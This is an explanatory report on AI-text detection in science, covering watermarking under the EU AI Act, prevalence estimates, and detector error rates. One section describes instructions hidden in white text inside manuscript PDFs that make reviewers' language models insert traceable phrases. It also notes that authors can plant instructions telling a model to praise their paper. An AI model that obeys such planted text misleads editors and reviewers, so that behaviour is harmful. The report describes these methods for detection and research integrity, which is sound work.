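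These academic tests used web pages, news and book summaries. No comparable tests exist for published papers, so we can only infer how watermarks behave there. An abstract of 250 words has perhaps 330 tokens, which is short for detection. A methods section is long enough, but its reagent names, quantities and stock phrases leave the model little choice of words. Anthropic says that factual passages and code carry less of its mark for this reason. Detection should be easiest in an introduction or discussion that a model drafted and the author barely changed. Polishing a draft with another company's model would weaken the first company's mark and might leave the second company's in its place.

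### Who marks text in late 2026

Until 2026 Google was the main company with a text watermark in a large public product. That changed with the European Union's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. It does not cover systems that only assist with standard editing and do not substantially change the user's input.

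A voluntary Code of Practice, final since 10 June 2026, explains how to comply. Images and PDFs can carry a signed label in the file's metadata, but plain text loses any such label when someone copies it. According to Delbianco and colleagues, the Code therefore accepts a single layer of marking for plain text, an imperceptible watermark, and requires it for anything longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. In their simulation, passages near that length could be too short for a firm conclusion after ordinary editing. They propose that detectors report "inconclusive" in such cases.

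The European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. Signing does not prove compliance. Companies that do not sign may comply by other means but must show that these are adequate.

The companies have gone about it differently:

- Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text. It marks the output of all models launched since 2 August, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and has been adding the mark to older ones. It does so worldwide, because it has no durable way yet to limit marking to one region.
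- OpenAI let developers who use its models through the programming interface opt in from October 2026. As Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reports, it planned to mark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex only in the EU.
- Google signed the Code on 24 July and already had SynthID.

A paper drafted with ChatGPT in Boston or Beijing may therefore carry no watermark, while one drafted with Claude does. Laws outside Europe do little to change this. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text, as the policy institute CEPA notes.

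Journals also need access to a detector. Anthropic's is in private preview for eligible organisations, such as regulators, news media, independent researchers and educational institutions, and for businesses that must check their own Claude output. OpenAI is giving researchers access first. The Code allows such restrictions on text detectors for as long as their results might mislead, provided verified experts with a legitimate need can still use them. Restricting access also makes evasion harder, because anyone with unlimited access could keep changing a few words and retesting a text until the detector stopped flagging it.

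Detectors with restricted access can also give limited information. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) points out that Google's Gemini returned only a yes or no. Without a score, an editor cannot set a stricter threshold for a decision with serious consequences. There is also no single place to test a manuscript against every company's key. The Code requires signatories to make their watermark detection interoperable by 2 February 2027. Even then, each additional watermark checked adds false positives, so a journal that tests for ten watermarks should expect up to ten times as many false flags as for one.

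### Hidden instructions in manuscripts

Conference organisers can plant a mark in machine-written peer reviews without help from the model's provider, because they control the manuscript, which a reviewer who wants such a review usually uploads to the model as a PDF. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, hid an instruction in that PDF, for example in white text on a white background at the end. The instruction told the model to include a particular phrase in its review. Organisers pick the phrase at random for each review and later search for it.

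Rao and colleagues tried three kinds of phrase: one of 1,200 opening phrases such as "This paper explores the key aspect", one of 1,000 rare technical terms, and an invented citation. The citation combined one of 9,999 common surnames with a year from 2014 to 2024, giving 109,989 possibilities. In tests on papers submitted to ICLR 2024, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the citation hidden in white text appeared in 98.6% of reviews on average. When they had another model paraphrase the reviews, 94–100% of the citations survived, depending on the model, but none of the fixed openings did.

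The organisers' random choice of phrases again bounds the false positive rate without assumptions about how reviewers write. If a batch of human-written reviews contains $N$ matches in total with phrases on a list of $W$ candidates, the chance that at least one review contains the phrase randomly drawn for it is at most $N/W$.

Rao and colleagues checked 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021, which had no hidden instructions. Each contained an average of 0.032 phrases from the citation list, or about 320 in all. Dividing by 109,989 gives a roughly 0.3% chance of even one false accusation in the whole batch. They then added 100 machine-written reviews with planted citations, and their test caught all 100 and flagged no others. It did equally well on 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024.

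Testing each review separately with the usual Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among all the tests, would have flagged no reviews. To keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5% across 10,022 reviews, each test would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 200,000, but the lowest rate possible with a list of 109,989 phrases is 1 in 109,989.

The choice of phrase matters a great deal. The average review already contained four to five of the 1,000 technical terms, so the bound $N/W$ was far above 1. To restore the guarantee, the test had to discard many reviews and terms, and it then detected at most 4% of the planted ones.

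A careful reviewer can get around the method. Pasting in only part of the text or cropping the last page removes the instruction. Moving it to a middle page reduced its success rate to 46% in one test and 21% in another; the tests used different phrases and ways of hiding them. Asking a model whether the file contains hidden instructions exposed the citation in 19% of cases. Authors can also hide their own instructions telling the model to praise the paper.

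ICML, another large machine-learning conference, used the method in 2026, when Nihar Shah, one of the method's inventors, was its scientific integrity chair. Reviewers worked under either Policy A, which banned language models, or Policy B, which let them use the models to understand a paper and polish their prose. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. The organisers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and hid instructions in every submission for language models to use two of them, drawn at random. The chance of drawing any particular pair is below one in ten billion. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instructions more than 80% of the time.

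The organisers acted only on reviews under Policy A, whose reviewers had agreed not to use models, and a person checked each flag in case the reviewer had merely mentioned the hidden text. They found 795 violating reviews by 506 reviewers. This was about 1% of all reviews, including those under Policy B, so the share under Policy A was higher. The conference rejected 497 submissions, about 2% of the total, because the reviewer their authors had to supply had broken the policy. It also deleted the offending reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool for using models for more than half of their reviews.

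The true number of violations was probably well above 795. The hidden instructions were public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and Agarwal and colleagues say they may have caught only the most careless reviewers, who uploaded the PDF and pasted the answer. The method could not detect reviewers who wrote a review themselves and then had a model polish it without uploading the paper, although Policy A forbade that too.

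The method doesn't work for manuscripts. A journal can alter the file it sends to reviewers, but it never sees the notes and prompts that an author's model uses to draft a paper. An editor who wants manuscripts to be watermarked has to depend on the model's provider.

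## What the methods report for the same scientific papers

Few researchers have access to a watermark detector, so estimates of how much scientific text is machine-written come from word frequencies and classifiers. Estimates for recent papers range from 12% to 89% and are hard to compare because most studies use different papers. Elazar and Antoniak ran both the mixture estimator and Pangram on the same collection of arXiv titles and abstracts.

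Elazar and Antoniak wanted to test the reasoning behind an arXiv policy. On 31 October 2025 arXiv announced that its computer-science section would stop accepting unpublished review, survey and position papers. It cited a rise in machine-written papers of this kind but gave no figures. Elazar and Antoniak sampled up to 500 papers a month from 2020 to 2025 in each of four fields, 124,461 in all. They used Google's language model Gemma 2 to sort the papers into review papers (including surveys and position papers) and other papers, and ran the mixture estimator on the whole sample. To save money, they ran Pangram on only 100 papers per field each month.

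The table gives the results for computer science. The figures for 2020–2022 are false positives, and the mixture estimates for 2023 and 2025 are corrected for them.

| Papers | Method | 2020–2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review papers | Mixture estimator | 13.1% | 12.9% | 28.2% |
| Review papers | Pangram | 0% | 7.4% | 43.3% |
| Other papers | Mixture estimator | 1.9% | 6.2% | 18.9% |
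| Other papers | Pangram | 0% | 2.7% | 23.3% |

Both methods estimate more machine text in review papers than in other papers, and both show a steep rise. Pangram's figures rose faster, from below the mixture estimator's in 2023 to above them in 2025.

Chance explains little of the 2025 gap for review papers. Pangram's sample contained roughly 110 review papers a year, so the 43.3% has a margin of error of about nine points, which still leaves it above 28.2%. The gap for other papers is less certain. Elazar and Antoniak scaled their results to all the computer-science papers posted in 2025, and their Pangram counts imply shares of 39.4% for review papers and 18.9% for the rest. By those counts, the two methods agree almost exactly on non-review papers.

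Pangram's figures also imply that there were about 4,800 machine-written review papers in 2025 and about 26,800 other machine-written papers, so arXiv's ban, which targets review papers, misses most of them. The ban most affects fields that publish many reviews. Nearly half of the papers in arXiv's Computers and Society category are review papers, compared with 2.4% in computer vision.

Elsewhere the methods mostly agree. The 2025 counts imply that the machine-written share in physics is 11.6% by the mixture estimator and 10.2% by Pangram. In statistics the shares are 9.8% and 11.6%. Mathematics is the exception, at 0.7% and 3.0%. A 2025 study by Liang and colleagues, which used another version of the mixture estimator, put the share in mathematics at 7.7% of sentences in abstracts by September 2024, while Elazar and Antoniak's counts imply about 0.6% for that year. Liang and colleagues used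 the full vocabulary, not only adjectives, and did not correct for false positives. Nobody has measured how much each choice contributes to the difference.

### Correcting for false positives

Elazar and Antoniak corrected the mixture estimates with the Rogan–Gladen adjustment, which needs both a false positive rate $f$ and a detection rate. They took $f$ from the 2020–2022 papers, separately for review papers and others. They had no way to measure the detection rate, so they assumed that the estimator misses nothing. The formula then becomes

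$$\text{true share}=\frac{\text{raw estimate}-f}{1-f}$$

For review papers $f$ is 13.1%. The published 28.2% for 2025 corresponds to a raw estimate of about 37.6%:

$$\frac{0.376-0.131}{1-0.131}=\frac{0.245}{0.869}=0.282$$

Subtracting 13.1 points gives 24.5%, which is too low because the estimator can produce false alarms only on text that people wrote. The full 13.1% would apply only if people had written everything. Dividing 24.5% by 0.869 corrects for this.

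The correction is wrong if the estimator's error on human writing changed after 2022, and small changes matter most when the true share is low. The raw estimate for review papers in 2023 was about 24.3%, and nearly half of that was false alarms. If $f$ had risen from 13.1% to 18% by then, perhaps because authors had picked up the models' vocabulary, the corrected estimate would fall from 12.9% to 7.7%, close to Pangram's 7.4%.

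No value of $f$ closes the gap in 2025. Even without any correction, the raw estimate of 37.6% is below Pangram's 43.3%. The assumption about missed text could account for it. If the estimator registered only 70% of the machine text in review papers, the formula would give

$$\frac{0.376-0.131}{0.70-0.131}=0.43$$

For other papers, the two methods would agree if the estimator had a detection rate of 81%. It could well miss the other 19%, because authors in 2025 used newer models than those its word frequencies came from. The methods also differ in that the estimator gives a share of sentences and Pangram a share of abstracts, so an abstract that a model partly wrote can count in full. Elazar and Antoniak counted every abstract that Pangram rated "Possibly AI" or higher, which is a fairly loose standard.

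Elazar and Antoniak then checked whether the results for abstracts held for the full papers. They obtained the full text of 430 computer-science papers from 2023 to 2025 whose abstracts Pangram had flagged, and Pangram flagged 57.9% of these texts. This reduces the machine-written share for 2025 to 26% of review papers and 16% of others. These figures leave out any paper with a human-written abstract and a machine-written body, because they did not test the full text of papers whose abstracts Pangram had not flagged.

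### Counts from classifiers

Li and colleagues ran their classifier, MELD, on a much larger collection of 5.9 million scientific texts from 2016 to July 2026. Of these, 5.7 million are sections from 1.3 million arXiv papers, and the rest are conference abstracts and summaries from peer reviews. They excluded every paper that MELD had seen in training. For each type of section and each field, they set the threshold so that 1% of texts from 2016 to 2022 scored above it.

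| Year | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv sections that MELD flagged | 0.8% | 0.9% | 4.1% | 10.5% | 23.0% | 25.4% |

Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they sampled equal numbers of sections from each year, and when they used only the first version of each paper, so neither the growth of arXiv nor later revisions of old papers explains the rise. New authors don't explain it either, since 77% of the 23,404 first authors with at least three papers before 2023 and at least three since scored higher in the later period.

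MELD's scores also rose among sections that it didn't flag. In 2025 the median section scored higher than 85% of the older sections, so half of the sections reached a level that only 15% used to reach. If human writing had not changed, a model must have been used on at least the difference, 35% of sections, more than the 23% that MELD flagged. The 1% threshold keeps false alarms rare but misses a lot of lightly edited text.

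Peer reviews contain more machine text than papers by the same measure. MELD flagged 38.6% of review summaries at ICLR in 2025.

Goldsmith-Pinkham ran Pangram on economics papers from arXiv and on working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US organisation whose affiliated economists circulate their work before publication. By September 2026, almost 50% of the arXiv papers and roughly 25% of the NBER papers had at least one 300-word window that Pangram classified as AI. Almost none did in 2022, and the share rose sharply in 2025. Pangram provided the credits for this analysis. The arXiv share may be about twice as high because arXiv accepts papers from a much wider range of authors than the NBER does.

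*Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated* (Noichl, 2026) used the detector MELD on philosophy papers from two open-access journals and two online archives. Noichl chose MELD because Pangram would have charged about five dollars per paper. The threshold allowed 1% false positives on papers from 2021 and 2022. In a sample of 11,954 published papers, the share of text above the threshold had reached about 12% by 2026. Noichl counted any text that had gone through a model, including for polishing. *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (Daily Nous, 2026), which republished the analysis, cautions that the figure depends on the detector and the false positive rate chosen.

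*How Heavily Are PhD Students Offloading Their Scientific Writing to AI?* (Gross, Shvadron and Zhang, 2026) examined the dissertations of nearly all US doctoral graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics since 2019. According to Weinberg (2026), in *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations*, the study found AI writing in 29% of those filed in 2026 and in none from before 2023. The 2026 rate falls between the economics and philosophy figures. The study tested every abstract and used a sample of complete dissertations to confirm that abstracts reasonably represent the full text.

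### How 89%, 57%, 23% and 12% can all be reported

The table lists these counts with the two highest estimates, which come from marker words. It also includes a biomedical count from *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026), in which Richard She of Nanyang Technological University used Pangram.

| Estimate | Source | Unit | Use counted | Field and year | Error control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
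| 89% | Holzwarth and colleagues | Whole paper | Any use that adds marker words | Biomedicine, December 2025 | Trend in word use, 2018–2022 |
| 57% | Siler | Whole paper | Marker words at a rate unusual before 2023 | Four publishers, 2025 | Distribution of rates in older papers |
| About 50% and 25% | Goldsmith-Pinkham | Paper with at least one flagged 300-word window | Text that Pangram classifies as AI | Economics on arXiv and at the NBER, 2026 | Almost no flags in 2022 |
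| 29% | Gross and colleagues | Dissertation, judged by its abstract | AI writing | US science and engineering, 2026 | None found before 2023 |
| 23.3% | Elazar and Antoniak, Pangram | Title and abstract | "Possibly AI" or higher | Computer science without review papers, 2025 | No flags in a 2020–2022 sample |
| 23.0% | Li and colleagues | Section of a paper | Generation or rewriting, including polishing | All arXiv fields, 2025 | 1% of 2016–2022 sections flagged |
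| 18.9% | Elazar and Antoniak, mixture estimator | Share of text in titles and abstracts | Text with the models' adjectives | Computer science without review papers, 2025 | Subtracts the 2020–2022 error |
| 12.4% | NTU | Paper with at least one flagged passage | Text that Pangram classifies as AI | Biomedicine, 2025 | Very few flags in earlier years |
| About 12% | Noichl | Share of text | Generation or editing in any form | Philosophy, 2026 | 1% false positives on 2021–2022 papers |

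The reported share of AI writing can differ more than tenfold depending on whether it is measured by paper, passage or word. Holzwarth and colleagues got 89% for whole papers but 40% for random 255-word passages from the same papers, using the same method. A count on the blog Leiter Reports (2026) found text that Pangram classified as AI in 25 of 165 law review articles from 2026, or 15.2%, but that text made up only 1.10% of the words in all 165.

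MELD's 23% would also be higher if it counted papers with at least one flagged section instead of individual sections. The arXiv papers in its study have about four sections each, so if flags fell on sections at random, about two thirds of papers would have at least one. If every section of a flagged paper were flagged, the share would stay at 23%. The actual share is somewhere in between, because in 2026 a section was about twice as likely as average to be flagged if another section of the same paper was.

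Word-frequency estimates and MELD's are much closer when the units of text are similar. For random 255-word passages from biomedical papers, Holzwarth and colleagues used word frequencies to estimate 7% for 2023, 21% for 2024 and 36% for 2025. MELD's figures for arXiv sections in the same years were 4.1%, 10.5% and 23.0%. The collections differ, but the word-frequency estimate is at most about twice MELD's, and both rise each year.

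The results also depend on how authors use a model. Marker words can reveal light model edits in text that Pangram often labels "Human". If most authors in a field wrote their own drafts and had a model polish them, the field would get a high word-frequency estimate and a low Pangram count. MELD also flags polished text, so its counts should fall between the two.

Estimates also differ by date and field. MELD's estimated share of machine text more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, so two sound estimates made a year apart can differ by a factor of two. Every method that measured both computer science and mathematics found far more machine text in computer science.

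### Surveys of researchers and disclosures by authors

Surveys offer a check that doesn't rely on detecting anything. Holzwarth and colleagues collected ten surveys that asked researchers about uses likely to affect a paper's text. The answers depend heavily on the use in question:

| When | Who answered | Use | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–August 2023 | 2,165 authors in PubMed | Writing or editing manuscripts | 22% |
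| November 2023–April 2024 | 816 researchers | Fixing grammar or rephrasing | 50% |
| November 2023–April 2024 | The same 816 researchers | Drafting paragraphs from ideas | 21% |
| March–May 2024 | 5,229 researchers | Editing their paper | 28% |
| March–May 2024 | The same 5,229 researchers | Writing the first draft | 8% |
| April–June 2024 | 226 medical researchers | Revision and editing | 8% |
| April–June 2024 | The same 226 medical researchers | Writing | 8% |
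| July–August 2025 | 341–557 people in academia, healthcare and other sectors | Writing assistance, such as copy-editing and translation | Over 70% |

In the surveys of 816 and 5,229 researchers, respondents were two to three and a half times as likely to use a model for editing as for drafting. The much smaller survey of medical researchers found no difference between writing and editing. The two larger surveys fit the idea that much of the gap between marker-word and classifier estimates comes from edited text. For 2024, the word-frequency estimate for full papers was 52%, near the top of the range for editing. MELD flagged 10.5% of sections, near the bottom of the range for drafting.

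The surveys don't show which estimate is right, though. Their figures for editing in the first half of 2024 range from 8% to 50%, which is consistent with almost any estimate for that year. They also count people, while the detection studies count papers. If 28% of researchers have a model edit their writing, a model will have edited 63% of papers that three authors independently work on, but only 28% of papers that one author writes. Holzwarth and colleagues suspect that respondents underreport their use, which would mean the true shares are higher. But people who use these tools may also be more likely to answer a survey about them, which would make the survey figures too high.

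Far fewer papers disclose AI use than either kind of estimate would suggest. Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, used language models to read the acknowledgments of all 11,718 NBER working papers issued from 2018 to October 2026. The share of papers disclosing AI use rose from none to about one in twenty. Pangram found AI text in about one in four papers from the same series, even though Wallsten's count also includes uses that leave no trace in the prose, such as coding.

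Some authors who did not disclose using AI may still have followed the rules. The American Economic Association asks authors to describe any use of AI in drafting or editing a manuscript, while the *Journal of Labor Economics* asks only about writing and substantial rewriting (Goldsmith-Pinkham, *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, 2026). Authors may also overlook a rule, because 34 of the top 50 economics journals have only a policy set by their publisher. But unclear rules probably don't explain all of the missing disclosures. An analysis of 5.2 million papers in 5,000 journals, most of which require disclosure, found a large gap between detected and disclosed use (Physics World, *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates*, 2026).

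### Differences that remain unexplained

The methods disagree most in biomedicine. For 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 77% of papers were machine-assisted, while Pangram found at least one machine-written passage in 12.4%. Both figures cover the same field and year and count a paper if a model was used on any part of it, so the sixfold gap must come from the kind of use each method detects, errors in the methods, or both.

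Light editing could explain much of the gap between 12.4% and 77%. If all the assisted papers were only edited, Pangram would have caught 16% of them (12.4/77). But in tests on short edited texts, it labelled 25% of edited peer reviews "AI" or "Mixed" and flagged 64% of refined abstracts. A full paper also gives it many passages to flag. Either authors edit more lightly than the researchers prompted for, or Pangram misses a good deal of the machine text in real papers, or the 77% is too high.

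The results for abstracts also differ between biomedical and arXiv papers. In December 2025, passages from biomedical abstracts and discussions had almost the same estimated share of machine-assisted text, 67% and 68%. By 2026, MELD's scores for arXiv discussions, conclusions and related-work sections had moved 1.6 to 3.4 standard deviations from their old levels, while those for abstracts had moved less than one. Biomedical authors may polish their abstracts more often than physicists and computer scientists do, or abstracts may be too short for MELD to score well.

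Two classifiers also disagree about whether authors use models mainly to polish text or to generate it. Of the arXiv sections it flags, MELD labels most as polished or paraphrased and fewer than 2% as generated from scratch. The detector built by Huang and colleagues labelled up to 31.1% of recent arXiv text as generated and almost none as polished. The two roughly agree on how much arXiv text involved a model, but a journal that allows polishing and forbids generation would reach opposite conclusions from them. Each classifier sorts a text by its resemblance to the examples its developers made. MELD's examples of generated text were mainly sections that models wrote from an abstract, while Huang and colleagues gave their models the rest of the paper. A passage that a model drafted from an author's detailed notes could therefore count as polished for one detector and generated for the other.

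## False positives on text written by people

A few wrongly flagged papers hardly change an estimate for a whole field, but a single false flag can keep a paper from being published. Early detectors made this mistake often. OpenAI launched a detector in 2023 and dropped it the same year because of its "low rate of accuracy", according to *America Has a Pangram Problem*. The blog essay *More Human Than Human*, by willfaitel, reports that in OpenAI's own tests the detector caught 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. At these rates, if one text in ten were machine-written, about three quarters of the detector's flags would be wrong.

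Other tools did no better. ZeroGPT, a free online detector, labelled the US Constitution as AI-written. Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 tools in 2023 and concluded that they were "neither accurate nor reliable". Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector* quotes this conclusion to sum up the period.

The best-known early result is that detectors often mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for machine text. Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. On average the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as machine-written, and 97.8% of the essays were flagged by at least one detector. The detectors raised almost no false alarms on essays by native speakers. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average share flagged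 fell to 11.6%.

The likely reason is that writers with a smaller English vocabulary stick to common words, which lowers the perplexity of their text. Schnell cautions that the figures describe the detectors of 2023 and may not hold for current ones.

### Error rates of current detectors

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an open classifier trained on output from GPT-2, a 2019 model. They collected 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, in six genres, and had four models write a counterpart to each passage on the same subject and of similar length.

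Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages at any threshold of 0.5 or higher on its scale from 0 to 1. That result is still compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.2%. Originality flagged 0.1% of the passages, GPTZero 0.7%, and the open classifier at least 90%.

Jabarian and Imas also found the threshold that best separated human from machine text in each genre, treating a false positive and a false negative as equally bad. The table gives the false positive rates at those thresholds.

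| Human text | Average length | GPTZero | Originality | Pangram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon reviews | 80 words | 2.4% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 words | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Blogs | 199 words | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| News | 460 words | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Résumés | 790 words | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Novels | 967 words | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0% |

False positives are most common on short reviews, partly because of how the thresholds were chosen. To catch nearly every machine-written restaurant review, the procedure set Pangram's threshold at 0.002, far lower than someone worried about false accusations would choose.

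An editor would care more about wrongly flagging human text than about missing machine text. Jabarian and Imas therefore propose that users first choose the highest false positive rate they will accept, which they call a policy cap, and then set each detector's threshold to meet it. Detectors with different scoring scales can then be compared by how much machine text each one misses.

| Cap on false positives | GPTZero misses | Originality misses | Pangram misses |
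| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.2–2.9% | 0.4–13.7% | 0.1–0.3% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 0.8–23.0% | 0.1–0.4% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 7.5–51.3% | 1.0–2.1% |

The ranges cover the four models that wrote the machine text. GPTZero detects no machine text at the 0.5% cap on false positives because it gave 0.7% of the human passages scores as high as those of machine text. No threshold can separate these passages from machine text, so GPTZero can stay under the cap only by flagging nothing.

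A sample of 1,992 passages is too small to test the cap in the last row. A single false positive gives a rate of 0.05%, which is five times the cap, and Pangram's actual rate in that row was 0.05%.

The false positive rate also depends on which labels count as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays that university applicants submitted before ChatGPT. Both rarely labelled an essay "AI". Counting "Mixed" labels as flags raised Pangram's false positive rate sharply, and GPTZero's rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted low-confidence labels.

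### Scientific text and the author's first language

None of the six genres is scientific. The largest test of Pangram on papers is still Nakajima and Mizuno's, in which it flagged one of 5,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. In June 2026, Epoch AI ran a small test on 165 passages of about 500 words that scientists had posted to arXiv before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality flagged one. But Originality also flagged 16 of 165 passages of fiction, so a detector's false positive rate in one genre is a poor guide to its rate in another. The arXiv passages came from 33 well-known scientists, who may write more distinctively than the average manuscript author.

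Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, looked at authors' language background. Pratama ran three tools that rank high in a Google search on 72 journal abstracts published by 2021. Half came from authors at institutions in five English-speaking countries, and half from authors in countries where most people do not speak English. Country is a rough proxy for native language, since a Chinese scientist working in Ohio would count as a native speaker. One of the tools, DetectGPT, is a website that shares its name with the training-free method.

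| Tool | Native group flagged | Non-native group flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPTZero | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| ZeroGPT | 7 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| DetectGPT | 10 of 36 | 13 of 36 |

The two weaker tools' results differed between the native and non-native groups by only two and three abstracts, in opposite directions, which is well within chance. This sample therefore does not show the bias that Liang and colleagues found, though 36 abstracts per group are too few to reveal a small bias. After a model polished the abstracts for readability, however, GPTZero rated 25% of the non-native group's abstracts as entirely AI, compared with 11% of the native group's.

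Using several detectors may not help an editor who acts on any single flag. At least one tool flagged 32 of the 72 abstracts (44%), but requiring two tools to agree would have reduced that to three (4%).

A larger study, *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026), suggests that style alone can raise or lower a detector's score. The researchers obtained manuscripts by non-native writers from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the three. Each manuscript came in two versions, before and after human editing. They ran 13 openly available detectors at their default settings, and the false positive rates for manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 ranged from 0% to 100%.

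The highest and lowest false positive rates mostly reflect the detectors' thresholds. A detector that flags every human manuscript has a default threshold that doesn't suit academic prose. Raising it would fix that, but the detector would then catch somewhat less machine text. A false positive rate of zero doesn't show that a detector works well, either. Binoculars flagged almost no human manuscripts, but in the test by MELD's developers it also caught only 0.6% of current machine text.

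Comparing versions of the same manuscript is more informative, because the author and content stay the same. Human editing raised the share of manuscripts flagged by Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6%, but lowered the share flagged by MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%. An author who pays a professional to correct the English can therefore be newly flagged by one detector and cleared by another, even if no language model was used. The study included no native writers, so it can't show whether non-native writers are wrongly flagged more often overall. *Who Writes What* (2025) compared writers with different levels of English and found that proficiency consistently affected the accuracy of the detectors it tested.

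A high flag rate among non-native authors can also mean that they use models more. Kapadia, writing for the editing company Enago, describes a study of dermatology research letters by Wang and colleagues. The detector flagged non-native authors more often than American ones in letters from 2024, but there was no major gap in letters from 2020. If the detector were biased against non-native English, there should have been a gap in the older letters too, so most of the 2024 gap probably comes from real use of models.

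### Short, predictable and already published text

Short texts are one cause of false positives. MELD's false positive rate rose to 5.5% on texts of at most 192 words. On passages of under 50 words in Jabarian and Imas's collection, Pangram flagged 1.9% of Amazon reviews and 2.5% of restaurant reviews, and GPTZero flagged about 3% of each. Most abstracts are shorter than the 300-word minimum that Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, recommends for its detector. Turnitin reported that the detector flagged non-native writers significantly more often only on texts below that minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

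Conventional prose is the second cause of false positives. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that detectors respond to habits such as grouping ideas in threes or opening a sentence with "notably", though a good detector weighs the whole text (*Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, 2026). People have these habits too, and scientific writing encourages some of them and leaves few ways to phrase routine details such as sample size. Writers with unusual styles may also be wrongly flagged. Some autistic people report that detectors and readers mistake their prose for a model's, but the evidence so far is anecdotal.

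The third cause is that perplexity-based detectors can flag human text that a model has memorised. In late 2022 the science blogger Janelle Shane tested a passage from her 2019 book, and one detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written it.

Testing on old papers can overstate the false positive rate of a detector that flags text a language model predicts well, because the model may have memorised those papers but not a new manuscript. Such tests can also understate the rate for a trained classifier if its developers trained it on the same papers.

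### Many windows in one paper

A full paper has enough words to judge, but a detector that scores it window by window, as Pangram does, has more chances to be wrong. If the false positive rate per window is $f$ and errors in different windows are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a paper of $n$ windows is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

A human-written paper of 6,000 words contains 20 windows of 300 words. At a false positive rate of 0.4% per window, close to GPTZero's on the novels above, the chance that at least one window is flagged is $1-0.996^{20}$, or 7.7%, if the windows are independent. At 0.01%, the chance is 0.2%. A journal that received 1,000 such papers and investigated every paper with a flagged window would wrongly suspect about 77 papers at the first rate and 2 at the second.

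Errors in real papers are correlated, because a single author wrote all 20 windows in much the same style. If false flags fell on only a few authors and hit every window they wrote, 0.4% of papers would have one. If errors were independent, 7.7% would, so the true figure lies somewhere between the two. Clustering also weakens the remedy of requiring two flagged windows. That rule cuts the chance of a false alarm from 7.7% to 0.3% when errors are independent, but it does much less when they cluster by author. The people it still wrongly flags are those whose natural style resembles a model's.

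Pangram flagged a window in almost none of Goldsmith-Pinkham's economics papers from 2022. A 12,000-word paper has 40 windows, so if Pangram falsely flagged 0.4% of windows, about 15% of human-written papers of that length would contain a false flag. Its false positive rate per window on economics prose must therefore be far below 0.4%, unless the errors cluster very strongly within papers.

### The 2026 dispute over single verdicts

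In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing placed its winning story under review, days after awarding the prize. The journalist Vauhini Vara had reported in *The Atlantic* that the detector Pangram flagged nearly all of the story as AI-generated. Its Zimbabwean author, Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, says that it is "entirely my work", according to The Week's *Pangram* (2026). Conferences use the same detector on papers, so the same dispute can arise there.

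The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, argues that a detector's accuracy does not justify concluding that a particular person used a model. Overall accuracy depends on how much of the test set is machine-written. Bender also criticises how Pangram advertises its results. One page on the company's site reports that the detector missed two of 1,000 texts by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash but gives no figure for human text. Another reports zero false positives on 25,996 student essays but gives no figure for machine text. A program that always answered "human" would also produce zero false positives. Bender finds the perfect score suspicious, because in language research such scores often mean that test data leaked into the training data. Bender also argues that errors do more harm to Black writers, because publishers and readers already demand more proof of authorship from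 them.

Bender is right about each of those pages taken alone, but independent tests have measured both kinds of error on the same detector. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of Jabarian and Imas's human passages and missed only 1–3% of the machine ones. A program that always gave the same answer could not do both. Leakage is harder to rule out, because most tests use public text. The admissions essays are the best evidence against it, since applicants don't normally publish them, and Pangram rarely labelled the old ones "AI".

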